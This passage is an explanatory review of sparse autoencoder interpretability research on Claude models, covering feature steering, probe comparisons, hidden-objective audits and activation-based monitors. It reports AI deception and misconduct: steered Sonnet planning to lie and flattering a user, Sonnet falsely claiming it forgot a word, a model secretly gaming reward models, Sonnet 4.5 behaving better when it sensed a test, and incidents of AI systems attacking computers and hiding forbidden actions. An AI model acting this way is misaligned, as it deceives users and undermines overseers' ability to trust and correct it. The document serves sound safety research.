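The sycophantic-praise feature activates on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". The researchers told Sonnet they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asked for its opinion. By default, Sonnet answered that the saying was a well-known old idiom, explained its meaning, and called it a good one. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would enter the annals of history, and ended, "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!" It also accepted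 the false claim that the user had invented the phrase.

In the secrecy experiment, Sonnet could reason in a scratchpad before answering. With a feature for secrecy or discreetness set to 5 times its maximum activation, it wrote a plan in the scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. The text that activates this feature most is about keeping things quiet, such as covert operations, secret court orders and donations under a false name. Little of it involves lying, so the effect of steering was related to the feature's label but went further than the label suggests.

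In the third case, the researchers started with a false statement that Sonnet made without steering. They gave Sonnet a word and asked it to forget the word. A transformer cannot do this, because the word stays in the text it processes for every new token, but Sonnet reliably claimed to have complied. The researchers examined the features active just before this reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum before the final reply, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

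This case is the closest of the three to a practical use, since the researchers found the feature by examining a falsehood and then used it to correct that falsehood. But they tested only one prompt, and they knew beforehand that the answer was false. They did not report whether clamping an unrelated feature to the same strength would also have disrupted the false reply. Sonnet may also have been going along with an odd request, as a person might by saying "consider it forgotten", which is a mild form of deception.

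### What the presence of a feature implies

Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to confuse knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model that learns to predict human writing needs some representation of deceit, because people often write about it, and a deception feature is evidence of that knowledge. The secrecy experiment also shows that Sonnet can write a plan to lie when someone pushes a feature far beyond its normal range. It does not show how often Sonnet lies to users. Measuring that would require studying the unsteered model, and only the forgotten-word case began with that model's behavior. Anthropic made the same point about flattery, saying that the feature means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

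To find features that are active when people ask Sonnet about itself, the researchers collected the features most active on questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and removed those also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, insincerely saying one is fine, and artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

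This isn't necessarily alarming, since, as the authors point out, a model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it was trained to be harmless. But they do think the results show that Sonnet's picture of its assistant character draws on common stories about AI. Another feature seems to support the character directly. When the team clamped this feature to −2 times its maximum and asked the model who it was, Sonnet called itself "a person who is here to help you".

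### Steering vectors from a few examples

Researchers could already steer models without an SAE. A common method is to run the model on text that contains a concept and text that does not, average the activations for each, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting steering vector to the model's activations pushes its output towards the concept.

Lindsey compared this method with feature steering on seven concepts, building each vector from the few examples that had been enough to find the feature. Feature steering worked for all seven concepts, while the vectors did about as well for only two, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, no vector strength that Lindsey tried gave a useful result.

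The team chose the seven cases from those in which feature steering had already worked, so its perfect score was guaranteed. Lindsey also adjusted the strengths by hand and judged the results by eye. The steering vectors came from very few examples, whereas the SAE had already trained on an enormous number of activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, with more examples, steering vectors might match or beat features. They expect the main advantage of features to be in discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as internal conflict in the forgotten-word case.

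### Side effects

Five months after the paper, Durmus and fifteen colleagues, not including Templeton, measured how steering affects Sonnet's results on whole benchmarks. Their study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), covers 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 lowered the model's scores on general-knowledge questions only slightly, but the scores fell sharply beyond that range. If the units match those of the original paper, the sycophancy and secrecy experiments were at the edge of that range and the Golden Gate experiment was well outside it.

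Even inside the range, many effects were hard to predict. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%, although the feature is not especially active on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

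Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives gave the best results, reducing bias scores in all nine categories tested. The multiple-perspectives feature did this without lowering accuracy on the bias benchmark. In a small comparison, though, ordinary prompting was about as well targeted as steering.

Anthropic attributes the surprises to how the team identified features. It used the text that activates them, which need not match their effect on the output. The experiments in the original paper show that effects often match labels in examples the researchers chose, but a feature that matches its label in one conversation could still have other effects elsewhere.

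### Comparisons with other methods

The most systematic test of SAE steering was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Stanford. It compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer in the style of Golden Gate Claude that ignored the question completely would therefore score zero.

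They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the group's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
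| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The difference of averages had failed as a steering vector in five of Lindsey's seven cases. Here it used 72 examples with each concept and 72 without, and it beat SAE features. So the advantage Lindsey found seems to depend on having very few examples.

In the last two rows of the table, using labelled examples to pick the feature made SAEs far better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and nothing in the loss rewards a feature for having a particular effect on the output. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) tries to address this by also training features to predict the next layer's sparse code.

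The benchmark was somewhat unfair to SAEs. Its concepts came from automatic labels for the features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often shallow and partly explain the poor scores. Their main experiments also added a fixed multiple of the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give SAEs a fairer test. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They kept the 50 best matches, clamped those features as Templeton and colleagues had, and chose a separate strength for each. On several forums, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

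This is a large improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is rough. AxBench tested every method on the same list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Their concepts were also easier than AxBench's, since prompting scored higher on them too, and the LoRA figure came from AxBench's list. Their result shows that carefully chosen SAE features can steer a model well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user has in mind.

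Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper also used steering mainly to test whether features had the expected effects, and left a rigorous comparison of steering methods to later work.

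## What the work offers AI safety: claims, criticism and later evidence

Templeton and colleagues hoped that developers could one day use features to tell reliably whether a model was lying, and to detect and stop very harmful behaviour such as help with biological weapons. They wrote that many of their features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not yet shown any to be useful.

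Olah wrote the paper's discussion and, with Lindsey, its section on safety-relevant features. Templeton co-authored the paper but does not appear to have published separate views on safety, so the paper's views are best read as the team's. In a recorded discussion that Strad summarised, the researchers said they were motivated by the practical aim of making AI systems safer and cared less about publishing papers. Strad does not record who made which point.

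The team cared more about when features for things like betrayal activate than about the fact that they exist. They wanted to know which features are active during a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training), and whether they could use features to detect that further training had made bad behaviour more likely. In their most ambitious example, keeping certain features inactive might give high assurance that a model would not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction.

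Olah also described interpretability as a possible "test set for safety". A model might behave well in every situation its developers try and then badly in one they did not foresee, and examining its internals might give some warning. This works only if features keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs. Encouragingly, the paper reports that features learned from text alone also respond to images, and that the security-vulnerability feature responds both to discussions of insecure code and to the code itself. So an SAE trained on enough text about deception might also detect actual deception. But a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is an easy test because nobody took it to fool the SAE, whereas people write jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests.

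Linear probes already offered a way to look for a concept inside a model with less compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise one concept, such as lying, in a model's activations. The team argued that an SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then supplies millions of features, whereas each probe needs its own dataset. The paper also cites a model that learned to play the board game Othello to show why it helps to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Researchers first looked for directions meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the model represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

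### Casper's predictions

On May 5, 2024, sixteen days before the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. By his count, the paper did only the first three. He credited it with a proof of concept on a useful kind of task, but not with finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least about as well as existing methods could.

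The paper achieved everything he had thought more likely than not, and nothing else, yet he wrote that it had underperformed his expectations. Under his scoring rule, an achievement he had given probability $p$ earned $1-p$ points if it happened and $-p$ if it didn't. The paper's total was −0.74. Since three of the achievements happened, his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement.

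That shortfall is small, and Casper's larger complaint doesn't depend on it. He thought Anthropic kept publishing hand-picked demonstrations without testing them against other methods, and described them too broadly, with claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." He had begun to wonder whether the research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work, meaning that it used the language of safety to win favour with the press, the public and governments. He pointed to a policy memo that claimed recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

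Several people replied that the venture capital firm a16z, which wrote the memo, was to blame for that. Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, and the paper expresses doubt about whether its training objective captures what the researchers care about. Others defended the choice of experiment, arguing that it was an open question whether SAEs would work on a large model, and that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. One commenter said they would side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the method's robustness within a year.

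Someone also asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen their edits after seeing which features they had. He wanted them to choose a list of edits first, then try to make them with SAEs and with rival methods. AxBench later did roughly this for steering, and SAEs performed poorly.

### SAEs against linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also worked extensively on SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a task people would want done even if they didn't care about interpretability. The group included Callum McDougall, a co-author of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper.

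The researchers trained the probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do well on this test, because it would pick up the essentials of harmful intent and have less room to learn accidental patterns.

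Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the full activations ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly. It scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts well. A probe with about twenty features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

One possible explanation was that the SAEs had not been trained on real chatbot replies. The Sonnet SAEs' training data had a similar omission, which Templeton and colleagues listed as a superficial limitation. Further training on chat data closed only about half the performance gap for the DeepMind researchers' SAEs. The SAEs' reconstructions also lacked some relevant information. With the original SAEs, a linear probe that used the reconstruction in place of the original activation lost 0.0009 points on the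 training prompts but 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. This counts against the "test set" idea, because the information the SAE discarded mattered most on the inputs that such a test is for.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent might be a mixture of many concepts and so have no feature of its own, or it might have one that the SAEs missed. They also pointed out that their result understates what SAEs contributed. While inspecting features, they noticed that one for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

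Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across a wide range of datasets. SAE probes rarely outperformed other methods, and simple methods could match SAEs even at finding flaws in data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they had wanted SAEs to do better and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they built a strong baseline. Bricken and others at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

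A linear probe is therefore usually the better tool for someone who knows what they are looking for and has labelled examples, and it takes far less compute. These studies provide less evidence about the paper's other argument, that SAEs find things nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is a small example of such a discovery, though it revealed more about a dataset than about the model.

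Such failures are hard to diagnose because there is no list of a model's true features, which Templeton and colleagues counted among their main limitations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. This shows that an SAE can miss most of the true features, but the 9% figure doesn't carry over to Sonnet because nobody knows how closely the synthetic data resembles the activations of a real language model.

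DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on SAEs in 2025, citing its own results and other groups' failures in using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. In December, Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained the wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and would work directly on safety problems, using measurable tasks to check their progress.

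### Looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic then tried SAEs on a task closer to the original hope for them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal, which was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The model did this by catering to their supposed quirks, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model.

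Three of the teams worked out the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. That is fair, but the exercise can't show how much the SAEs added, because the training data contained documents that described the reward models' quirks.

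Later in 2025, Anthropic used SAE features in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers looked for features that grew more active late in training, and many of these concerned fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so its good results depended partly on those representations.

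This is a real safety use for features like those Templeton's team had found. It also influenced DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda listed the Sonnet 4.5 work first among the case studies that had shaped his thinking.

### Features across layers

Templeton's later papers address a different limitation, cross-layer superposition. An SAE describes one layer at a time, but training does not particularly favor keeping a feature in one layer. Using the residual stream had only partly avoided the problem, because a feature that later layers complete still looks incomplete in the layer the SAE describes. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah listed this as one of the next five hurdles for the field.

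In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton, Marcus, Conerly, Batson and Olah described the sparse crosscoder, which is an SAE that covers several layers at once. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, then

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} \mathbf{e}_i^{\ell} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\ell} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{c}^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}.$$

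Each feature has a single strength $f_i$, which depends on all the layers together, and a separate arrow $\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$ for each layer it helps to rebuild. Suppose a model detects at layer 10 that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the residual stream carries this through to layer 29. Twenty separate SAEs, one per layer, could each learn their own bridge feature, and a researcher would have to match them up, whereas a crosscoder can learn a single feature for all twenty layers. A crosscoder can also be trained on two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to find features that only one of them has. This gave the team a way to investigate its earlier question about what further training changes.

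Crosscoders do not remove the need for large amounts of compute. A feature that spans twenty layers needs twenty encoder and twenty decoder vectors, the same number as twenty ordinary SAE features, so crosscoders save compute only by needing fewer features. They also do not show how one feature causes another. Templeton had worked on this problem too, as first author of a January 2024 note, *Predicting future activations*. The Sonnet paper cites the note among the early work on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of the model from its input.

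*Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), led by Emmanuel Ameisen with Templeton among many co-authors, combines the two ideas. It replaces all the model's MLPs with the features of a "cross-layer transcoder". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, the researchers copy over the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. They also add back whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model. With the attention patterns and these corrections held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant weight. The researchers can draw every such effect as an arrow, delete the weak ones, and follow the remaining paths from the prompt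 to the answer.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues could identify the features that mattered when Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, but could not trace the steps between them. Lindsey and colleagues later traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

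They also traced a version of Haiku that had the hidden objective from the auditing exercise, and found that features for the reward models' quirks were active whenever it spoke as the assistant, even when the quirks were irrelevant. But they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. It also doesn't solve the lack of a ground truth.

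### From features to text

Anthropic's newer tools try to put activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. The basic design is the same as an SAE's, with text in place of the list of active features. Templeton is not an author. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the three joint first authors, had earlier led the negative study of SAE probes.

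Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool beat the baselines. They could succeed without access to the model's training data, which all the winning teams in the 2025 exercise had.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. An improved version in October 2026 more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

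In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had become more urgent.

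Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey also cites real incidents, including AI systems that attacked people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To investigate these, the team needs to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

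Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are now based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
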